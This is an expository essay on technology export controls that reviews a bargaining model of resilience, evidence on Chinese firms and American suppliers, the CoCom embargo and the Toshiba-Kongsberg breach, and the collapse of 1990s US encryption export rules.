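In this model two countries bargain over a prize, and conflict follows if they fail to agree. A country that would suffer less in a conflict can hold out for more. Kooi calls this quality resilience and measures it as a country's welfare in conflict minus its welfare in peace. Under a standard theory of bargaining, the outcome for a country is:

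Welfare = peacetime welfare + w × own resilience − (1 − w) × adversary's resilience + a constant

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the adversary's bargaining strength. Governments bargain, but private firms make many of the decisions that determine resilience, such as where to build a factory. A firm earns the market return on its factory but nothing for the better terms the factory later helps its government obtain. It therefore invests too little in anything that would be especially valuable in a conflict.

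The remedy is a subsidy equal to w × (price in conflict ÷ price in peace − 1), where the prices are those of the equipment or plant being subsidized. If a war would double the price of a chip factory and w is 0.5, the right subsidy is 50%. Kooi also simulated a war over Taiwan. When the war in the simulation cuts off only the trade between Taiwan and the United States, extra American investment is most valuable in chipmaking.

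The same reasoning gives less support to trade restrictions. A country that worries about losing its factories to cheap imports should subsidise the factories, because a tariff also makes the goods more expensive for everyone who uses them. Kooi argues, for instance, that Germany should have considered taxing investment that depended on Russian gas, but should not have restricted the gas itself.

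Export controls differ because they aim to weaken the adversary. The adversary's resilience has a minus sign in the model's equation, so lowering it helps. But the main ways to lower it in the model involve trading more in peacetime. A country can trade freely, so that the adversary has more to lose, and commit to cutting off trade in a conflict. It can also steer the adversary's investment towards things that would then lose their value. Russia, for example, might sell gas cheaply so that Germany builds factories that need it. By that logic, the United States should want Chinese data centres to be full of American chips.

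This is a formal version of the leverage explanation, and it shows how far leverage and denial can diverge. Its weakness is the assumption that the adversary's policies are fixed. A real government would notice the trap and pay its own firms to develop substitutes. The bargaining advantage also has to outweigh what the chips add to the adversary's military strength in the meantime, the harm that Gowa's theory emphasises. That harm could be large for AI chips, because a data centre is useful as soon as it opens, even in peacetime.

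### How Chinese firms responded to a 2007 rule

How much of a delay a target can undo is partly an empirical question. The best evidence on how firms react comes from a rule that BIS issued in June 2007, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). It began requiring a licence to export certain goods to China if the exporter knew that they were for a military end use. *Securing our Exports to China* defends the rule by citing China's rapid and opaque military modernisation, including an anti-satellite test that January.

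Researchers usually struggle to measure the effect of an export control because they can't tell what would have happened without it. This rule offers a comparison because BIS controlled only some of the goods in its 2006 draft, which covered 77 categories of the customs statistics. After companies commented, BIS reviewed each item's military use, the size of US exports and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59.

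In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods BIS left out of the controls. They followed both groups to 2013, using customs records, official surveys of manufacturers and patent applications. They compared firms within the same county and year, so a local boom or a new provincial subsidy would not distort the result unless it favoured one group.

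The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries did not make up for the loss.

The affected firms also did more research. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%, relative to the comparison group. Patents in the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%, and patents on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms did more than copy the parts they had lost. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

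Chinese companies that made controlled goods and sold them to affected firms reacted more narrowly. Their patents related to those goods rose by 361%, though this was only about 0.07 extra patents per firm each year, and their other patents did not change significantly. Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available, so a supplier that tried to develop a substitute and went out of business before then would be missing from the data.

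BIS did not choose the 18 categories at random, so importers of the two kinds of goods may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increases in patents and inventors remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Results from another method were in the same direction but less certain. The finding that firms innovated more seems fairly solid, but the exact estimate of 49.1% is much less so.

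Patents are also an imperfect measure of substitution. A firm that applies for a patent claims to have something new, but it may still be unable to make the denied item at the same quality and price. Granted patents also rose, which is some evidence that firms were not simply copying foreign technology. But a firm that has to reinvent a part it used to buy will also spend more on research, and the country may be no better off. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or led to substantial gains in productivity.

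In the formula's terms, the study shows that a is greater than zero and that firms work to raise it. It doesn't show that the rule failed, since a military planner in Washington might have been content to halve these firms' purchases of the goods for six years, even if the firms filed more patents.

The result may carry over only partly to leading-edge chips. Before 2007, BIS had not thought the goods it controlled that year sensitive enough to need a licence for China, and a capable manufacturer could probably have made many of them. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that only one company makes, along with materials and experience that a firm can't get by hiring a few more inventors. The same increase in effort should therefore make up less of the delay, and China still has far less AI computing capacity than the United States.

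The Chinese response to controls on AI chips may also be stronger than the response to the 2007 rule. That rule affected scattered companies, whereas the chip controls threaten a national priority and have drawn in the Chinese state. When every Chinese buyer loses access at once, domestic toolmakers and chipmakers also gain a large protected market. These forces work slowly, so the 2007 evidence is a better guide to the direction of the Chinese response than to its speed.

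### What American suppliers lost

Exporters' losses are easier to measure, at least for companies with traded shares. For the Federal Reserve Bank of New York study *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected every addition of a Chinese organisation to three BIS lists: the Entity List, the Military End-User List, and the Unverified List, which covers buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. They used a database of business relationships to find the listed organisations' American suppliers.

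The share price estimates cover 250 export-control listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. They are based on each supplier's abnormal return, the part of its share price movement that the market as a whole and other standard factors don't explain. By this measure, the suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5% in the 20 days after a listing, or $857 million per company and about $130 billion for all 156.

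This is a one-off fall in the companies' value, not an annual loss of sales. It reflects investors' expectations, including the chance of more controls and perhaps of Chinese retaliation, so L may include some of R. The average also depends heavily on a few very large companies.

Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Banks charged them more for credit and lent for shorter periods. If the comparison companies also lost business because Chinese buyers or American managers feared further controls, the actual losses were larger than these figures.

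In the three years after a listing, the suppliers gained no significant number of new customers at home or in allied countries, so their total number of customers fell. They also pulled back from Chinese companies that were not on any list. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers than comparable exporters did and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They probably feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one, and that BIS would list that customer next. A rule aimed at one company can therefore cost exporters much more than that company's orders.

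The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already supplied them saw their revenue rise. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which sold more equipment to Chinese chipmakers for years before the Dutch government restricted its exports.

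After 2007, by contrast, importers failed to replace American goods with goods from elsewhere. The two results are compatible because one study measures purchases of particular products while the other mostly counts business relationships, and a company can replace every supplier it lost but still have worse parts.

Lost sales could also reduce American research, a more worrying possibility for Washington. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models how losing the Chinese commercial market would lower chipmakers' revenue and, through it, their R&D. The evidence from suppliers supports the fall in revenue better than the fall in R&D. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, and they interpret this as a sign that the companies' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. But a company could maintain its capital spending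 while cutting research.

### Paying exporters for their losses

Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, propose that the government combine stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. They put the suppliers' stock-market loss at more than $150 billion, higher than the Federal Reserve study's own figure, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact amount.

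Bloomfield and Gordon base their case partly on history. In 1960 the US government funded 65% of the country's R&D, and technology companies had little wish to anger their largest backer. By 2024 the government funded 19% and business funded 75%. Meanwhile, Chinese orders had grown to more than a fifth of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. These companies now have good reason to fight export controls and not much to lose by doing so. According to Bloomfield and Gordon, policy therefore swings between strict and lax. Chinese buyers stockpile equipment in the lax periods, and American companies can't plan around either policy.

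One objection is that lost Chinese sales don't matter while chipmakers are selling everything they can produce. If Nvidia can sell each chip to someone else, the control somewhat lowers the price it receives and has almost no effect on American innovation. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that output may not change in the short run, but reply that companies plan research around the size of the future market. That is plausible in general, but less so for a company that expects demand outside China to exceed its capacity for years. Such a company would need little or no compensation.

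They also concede some merit in the complaint that the credits would be a handout to some of the richest companies in the world, but they answer that the government can target the credits at research spending rather than profits. This would help, but a company that cares mainly about lost profit will keep lobbying against the controls unless the credit leaves it nearly as well off as the Chinese sales would have. A credit that generous would pay for a good deal of research the company would have done anyway.

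A tax credit shifts the exporters' loss to taxpayers but doesn't remove it from the formula. If the government pays $15 billion to companies that have lost $15 billion, the country's total is unchanged. The credit is worth its cost only if it preserves research or keeps the control in place for longer. In the earlier example, where the rival undoes 30% of the delay, a control is worth $14 billion less if industry pressure weakens it from three years of delay to two. If compensation prevents that, it could be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't think it owes the companies anything.

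Crosignani and colleagues suggest a related policy of stimulating domestic demand for the products that companies can no longer export. That would address the failure to find new customers more directly than a research credit. It also fits Kooi's argument that a state should pay for the capacity it wants. But new chip factories take years to build, and a subsidised buyer at home may not want the same product as the lost buyer in China. The government would also have to estimate how much each company would have sold without the control, and the company asking for the money would know far more about that than the officials.

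## CoCom: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The seven founding members agreed on the framework in November 1949 and began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By the end of the 1980s, the seventeen members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom lasted 44 years, so its record shows how an embargo works after the target has had time to adapt and the allies' interests have diverged.

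### How the committee worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the members had probably never written their agreement down. They kept the committee's work secret, partly because some governments might have had to withdraw if their publics had debated it. West German officials told the OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it. The committee had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, according to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989).

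CoCom's members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members embargoed goods in the top grade and sold those in the middle grade only in limited quantities. They could sell goods in the bottom grade freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

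A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception. Representatives met every week to consider these requests, and a single objection blocked the sale, but they seldom objected. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests it handled, and the United States had opposed 30 of the 31. But the United States was also the largest applicant and received about half of the exceptions approved in 1978. Its firms led the world in computers, which made up most of the value of the exceptions.

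A government could go ahead with an export after CoCom refused it by declaring a national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments allowed exports without asking the committee. In 1976 the American toolmaker Cyril Bath applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Wrubel recounts that the US government first refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. The French had been exporting such presses without consulting the committee and had never admitted it. CoCom rejected the American application because the French sales were not officially acknowledged.

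Each member enforced the rules with its own laws, customs officers and police, and CoCom could not punish anyone. The United States was the only member to require licences for certain reexports of its goods.

At first, American aid also gave Washington leverage over its allies. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to only about $1.8 billion, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Washington never cut off an ally under the Act. The president could waive the penalty, and an exception granted by CoCom gave him grounds to do so.

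### The stricter list for China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, which applied tighter restrictions to China and North Korea than those on the Soviet Union. The gap became known as the China differential. China could get around many of the extra restrictions, because the Soviet Union, then its ally, could buy the goods and pass them on.

British exporters wanted the differential abolished. *Summary Report and Recommendations*, a declassified American document, records that Britain told Washington in January 1956 that it aimed to end the whole differential within a year. Meanwhile, as Hansard's *Trade with Russia and China* (1957) shows, Britain used the exceptions procedure to sell China goods that the Soviet bloc could already buy. In April 1957 Washington gave way to British and Japanese pressure and agreed to ease the controls on China somewhat.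 *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, adds that Washington proposed tighter controls on the European Soviet bloc at the same time.

After three more weeks of talks, Britain announced on 30 May that it would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Exporters had waited a long time for this, and one peer had raised the matter 67 times in two or three years (Hansard, 1957). Lord Lucan argued in the same debate that the differential had forced China to rely on the Soviet bloc for technical help, and that ending it would reduce that reliance. The China Committee soon stopped operating separately. The United States kept its own total ban until 1971, and the trade that Britain had sought was small at first.

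### From economic warfare to a lead measured in years

The length of the embargo list changed with the embargo's aim, according to a count reproduced by the OTA. The list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, when American officials wanted to weaken the economy that supported the Soviet army. After the armistice, the European members pressed for a list confined to goods of real military importance, and by July 1958 it had fallen to 118 items. It stayed at around 150 in the 1960s and 1970s.

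The Europeans had more to lose from a long list of embargoed goods. According to Wrubel, trade with the Soviet bloc made up only 1.7% of US exports, but 2% to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. Even President Eisenhower told his advisers that he considered most of the controls on Soviet trade silly.

In the late 1970s, following the Bucy Report of 1976, the Pentagon shifted its attention from products to know-how. A country that has learned to build computers no longer has to buy replacements when its old ones wear out. Officials increasingly judged the controls by how many years the West stayed ahead. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

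Focusing on know-how did not narrow the controls. The Bucy Report argued for restricting ordinary commercial computers because their wide use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington urged its allies to tighten controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

The United States also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, a purpose its allies had never agreed to. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, it imposed sanctions that reached European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, herself a critic of the Soviet Union, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

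### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers. Propellers are noisy partly because pressure changes around the blades create bubbles that collapse, and smoother, more exact blades reduce this noise. A milling machine that moves its cutting tool along many axes at once can follow a blade's curved surface closely. CoCom's rules barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machines with more than two axes.

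In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, refused a Soviet request for advanced milling machines. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that a French firm then apparently filled the order, to Toshiba Machine's frustration. The magazine's account comes from an investigation that Toshiba commissioned.

Soviet interest grew when John Walker's spy ring, which passed US Navy secrets to the KGB, revealed that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation contacted a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which approached Toshiba Machine. This time the president told the export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

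King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates the first deal to April 1981, when Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The company told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that the machines were a simpler model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computerised controllers and told its government a similar story. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million. When Soviet officials visited the factory, its engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and waited until everyone else had gone home to show what the machines could really do.

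A disgruntled employee of Wako Koeki eventually reported the sales. In another account, which may also be true, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine, but the executives stuck to their story while staff burned documents in the factory furnaces. The affair became public in March 1987, and Japanese police raided the company's offices that May.

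The criminal penalties were light. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the company was fined about $15,700 and the executives received suspended prison sentences. MITI's one-year ban on exports to communist countries cost far more, over $100 million according to King's College London. Senior executives at both Toshiba companies resigned, and Japan raised the maximum prison term for such violations to five years. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In Washington, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press, and the Senate voted to bar Toshiba's goods for up to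 five years.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* said the submarines grew silent only after the Japanese machines arrived, but other American officials later contradicted this. Toshiba employees said they had seen French milling machines at the Soviet site in 1983, although Toshiba had an obvious reason to publicise this. Soviet engineers were also making submarines quieter in other ways, such as coating their hulls. The first two Japanese machines were in place by December 1983, so they can't have caused any improvement before then. The machines probably helped, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

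### What the controls cost American firms

*An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987), a report by a National Academies panel published during the Toshiba affair, examined the costs of the whole system. It estimated that about 40% of US manufactured exports, worth some $62 billion in 1985, left the country under licences that exporters had to apply for. Ninety per cent of individual licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries. One American company spent 910 days getting permission to sell a $450,000 laboratory instrument to a medical institute in Eastern Europe, while a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc.

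The panel commissioned the consultant William Finan to estimate the cost of the controls. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, he put it at $9.3 billion for 1985, with a loss of 188,000 jobs. The estimate rests on the effects of a policy reversal. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half of the controlled categories of analytic instruments containing microprocessors, and eight months later it brought many of them back under control. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's consultants found that exports rose about 7% above the level they would otherwise have reached, then fell 12% below it.

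Finan took 10% as the typical loss and applied it to all individually licensed exports to CoCom countries other than Canada. Interviews suggested that losses were greater on exports to other Western destinations, so Finan used a higher rate for them. Finan used half the individual-licence rate for goods under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and a tenth of it for goods that needed no application.

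| Cost in 1985 | $ billion | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 | The 10% loss for instruments, adjusted by licence and destination |
| Lost sales to communist countries | 1.4 | A US share of unlicensed Western sales to the bloc of 10%, half the US share of world trade in manufactures |
| Administration | 0.5 | A survey of exporters |
| Reduced research | 0.5 | The share of lost revenue that firms would have spent on research |
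| Refused licences | 0.5 | The value of the refused sales |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | The usual profit margin on lost sales, including those of foreign subsidiaries |

The estimate relies too heavily on one small industry. Finan also counted some money twice, since the lost sales already include the revenue that would have paid for the lost research. Even accurate figures for lost sales would exaggerate the economic cost to the country. As the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains, that cost is the lost gains from trade, which are usually only a fraction of the lost sales. On the other hand, Finan left out small firms that never tried to export and customers who gradually gave up on American suppliers. The panel published the estimate but did not base its recommendations on it.

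Finan arrived at the $9.3 billion estimate by comparing the actual system with one in which every CoCom member applied the same controls. The figure is therefore roughly what American firms lost because Washington was stricter than its allies. The cost of the embargo as a whole could have been quite different.

The panel also examined a 1985 Pentagon study of the benefits of the controls. Pentagon experts had identified 79 of some 2,000 licence applications as involving important military technology, and estimated that refusing such sales cost the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The panel distrusted these figures, which ignored whether Soviet buyers could get the goods elsewhere. Still, it concluded that most of the benefit probably came from a narrow range of advanced goods, while the costs were spread across many ordinary ones. A shorter control list might therefore have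 kept most of the security benefit at a much lower cost, as the Europeans had long argued.

### Did CoCom slow Soviet computing?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three pessimistic lessons from CoCom. Control lists grow, the target gets hold of key technologies anyway, and the strain on alliances increases as the leading state tries to make its partners comply.

The controls could grow even though the list was about half as long in 1976 as in 1952, because a single entry can cover more goods as technology spreads. In 1985 the Commerce Department approved $26.1 billion of exports under its entry for computers, although the United States exported only $15 billion of computers that year. The approved total was higher mainly because the entry also covered other products containing a microprocessor. This kind of growth required no decision, so a veto in Paris could not stop it.

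The evidence that technology leaked is strong. From 1963 the KGB had a directorate for acquiring Western technology, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents. Soviet engineers based their Riad mainframes on IBM's machines and their Agat personal computer on the Apple II. Documents that French intelligence obtained from inside the KGB showed that 70% of the Western items the Soviets targeted and acquired were under some form of export control.

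The same documents also support the case for CoCom. The Soviet agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and American intelligence believed they paid at least twice the market price for smuggled goods. The National Academies panel concluded that controls made Soviet acquisition more expensive and hindered it, but rarely stopped it. The economist Philip Hanson, whose history of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

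The Pentagon calculated from the KGB documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno rightly treat this as a failure of the controls. But if acquiring Western equipment cut the lead by about six years, the equipment mattered a great deal, and stricter enforcement would have had some value. The figures are shaky, because officials within the Pentagon disagreed about the size of the lead. Mountain had put it at two to five years in 1978.

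Lind and Mastanduno reply that the Soviet Union's main obstacle was its own economy. Factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little by trying anything new. Copying American chips also kept Soviet engineers behind, because American designs had advanced by the time a copy was ready. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times counterclockwise.

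This is a good reason to doubt that the same embargo would work against a more capable country, but a weaker reason to think that CoCom achieved little. Soviet inefficiency slowed the search for substitutes, which probably made the controls more effective. CoCom most likely delayed Soviet military computing by an unknown number of years.

### What the allies wanted

The relative-power explanation, that states restrict technology to keep a lead over a rival, fits the broad history of CoCom well. None of the officials the OTA interviewed in West Germany and France questioned the need to keep military technology from the communist bloc. The embargo list grew during the Korean War and shrank when tensions eased. After China became Moscow's adversary, CoCom treated it more leniently than the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s, about two-thirds of the individual licence applications that the National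 Academies panel sampled were for goods that any CoCom member could send to China without asking the committee.

The explanation accounts less well for the disagreements among the allies. West Germany, which would have been a battlefield in any war with the Soviet Union, wanted a less restrictive list than the United States did. Some Europeans believed that trade made the Soviet Union less dangerous, so they could want security as much as the Americans did and still prefer a shorter list. They also had more sales to lose than the Americans did.

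Allies had an incentive to cheat as well. Suppose a French company can earn $10 million by selling the Soviet Union a milling machine, and NATO's navies must then spend $100 million to track quieter submarines. If France pays only 5% of that bill, it gains $5 million from a sale that costs the alliance a net $90 million. Gowa's argument that companies ignore the harm their sales do to national security also applies to governments, which can ignore the harm to their allies. One country's cheating also encourages others. Toshiba Machine broke the rules after seeing a French rival apparently profit from doing so. The French government later defended the French sale by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that the committee did not work very well anyway.

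Economic rivalry explains some of the distrust. French officials suspected that other members objected to a sale only until their own firms could make the same product. In 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract went to a French firm. The US government also often missed CoCom's 18-day deadline for deciding on exceptions, and some foreign businessmen concluded that it was stalling to help American companies. The OTA's evidence points at least as much to slow bureaucracy in Washington.

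Members still found CoCom useful after American aid was no longer a reason to comply. Japan, for example, could use the list as a polite excuse to refuse Chinese requests for equipment it didn't want to sell.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The members disbanded CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996 a larger group of countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology, and as of 2025 it had 42 participants, including Russia.

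Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom was because its participants have no common adversary. Most of them wanted to keep weapons from states such as Iran and North Korea, but the agreement names no targets. The participants maintain a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Under CoCom, a single member could veto another member's export of an embargoed item to the Soviet Union.

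Russia's membership makes this worse. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the control list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. China is not a member, and the participants have never agreed to treat it as a target. The most advanced chipmaking machines are on the Wassenaar list, but the listing does not oblige participants to withhold them from China. The United States therefore had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan to get them to restrict such exports.

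Some former American officials and analysts want a new CoCom aimed at China and Russia. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal organisation would force countries that trade heavily with China, such as South Korea, to choose sides in public, and some might refuse to join. CoCom's members avoided a similar problem by keeping their agreement informal and secret, even though they had much less trade with the Soviet Union to lose.

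## Encryption: the attempt to control software in the 1990s

In the 1990s the hardest American dispute over export controls concerned encryption software, which fitted on a floppy disk, unlike the two-storey machines at the centre of the Toshiba affair. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted to keep strong encryption rare abroad, but American software companies wanted to sell it there.

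### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, governments and armies bought nearly all encryption equipment, so the United States put it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled weapons. Civilian encryption grew rapidly in the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted a cipher developed at IBM, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its own sensitive but unclassified information. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

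Officials first tried to control the research itself. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts that the NSA hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing cryptographic work, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for its opinion. (Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, so neither was neutral.) The government then fell back on controlling exports.

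Munitions licences were poorly suited to software. The exporter had to name the actual customer, which a company selling through resellers often couldn't do, and approval took weeks or months. The State Department could refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent forever. The other was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, because companies had to show officials what a product could do before exporting it.

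The relative-power explanation fits these purposes only loosely. A state that wants to stay ahead of a rival can exempt its allies. But as Diffie and Landau point out, the NSA also eavesdropped on friendly countries. This helps explain why American companies needed permission to sell strong encryption even in Western Europe.

### Keys short enough to break

Officials tried to distinguish civilian encryption from military encryption by its strength, which Diffie and Landau compare to classifying guns by calibre. This test worked poorly because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a secret order.

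In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on a compromise. Companies could export mass-market software under the Commerce Department's looser rules if it used either of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys. The public keys that protected the exchange of those secret keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Banks could buy stronger products for money transactions, and the State Department generally let foreign subsidiaries of American companies have them too.

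A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker can simply try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message this way with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at MIT did it with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, longer keys would take this long:

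| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

On average an attacker finds the key about halfway through, and the student needed eight days. More computers would make a 56-bit key breakable too, since 10,000 of these machines could try every key in about 100 days. They would make no practical difference to a 128-bit key. Computers would have to double in speed 88 times before one of them could search 128-bit keys as fast as the student's machine searched 40-bit ones. (Public keys have to be longer for the same protection, because attackers have shortcuts. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit secret key with a public key of about 650 bits.)

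The 40-bit limit can't have pleased either side. The National Research Council found no specific analysis behind it and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Customers came to see it as too weak, but even weak encryption would have been a serious nuisance to the NSA if enough people had used it. An interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording, so it can't spend days decrypting each one. A very strong cipher also seemed to cost no more to build or run than a weak one, so buyers had little reason to accept a key length in between.

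### How the controls collapsed

In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Free copies spread over the internet, including to other countries. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, but the case ended without charges or an explanation.

MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, so a reader abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that its publication had something to do with the end of the investigation, but they offer no direct evidence.

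Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which condense a message into a short code, and Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department said Bernstein needed a licence to export the program, a version of it written out in English, and the academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and in June 1995 the department dropped its claim over the paper.

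A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, and on 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring them to get a licence before publishing was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts treat with great suspicion. The licensing process also lacked safeguards, since officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

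The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. Fletcher answered that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a function. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that most people who obtain it have no interest in reading it. An Ohio court had taken much the same view in 1998. The appeals court never settled the matter, because it withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case and then declared the case moot after the government changed the rules.

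By then the Commerce Department was in charge of commercial encryption, which President Clinton had ordered moved off the Munitions List in late 1996. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) by the Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, dates the bureau's first encryption rule to 30 December of that year. The transfer changed less than it seemed to, because many of the same staff moved across and the new rules denied encryption software the usual exemptions for published software, basic research and products already available abroad. The rules also treated posting a program on the internet as an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep it from going abroad.

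Meanwhile, the administration was trying to trade export permission for access to keys. Clipper, a 1993 standard with a built-in way for the government to read messages, had attracted few users. In 1996 officials offered to let companies export DES products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", which was much the same idea under a new name. The government gave up on this before the two years were over and loosened the rules for 56-bit products in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

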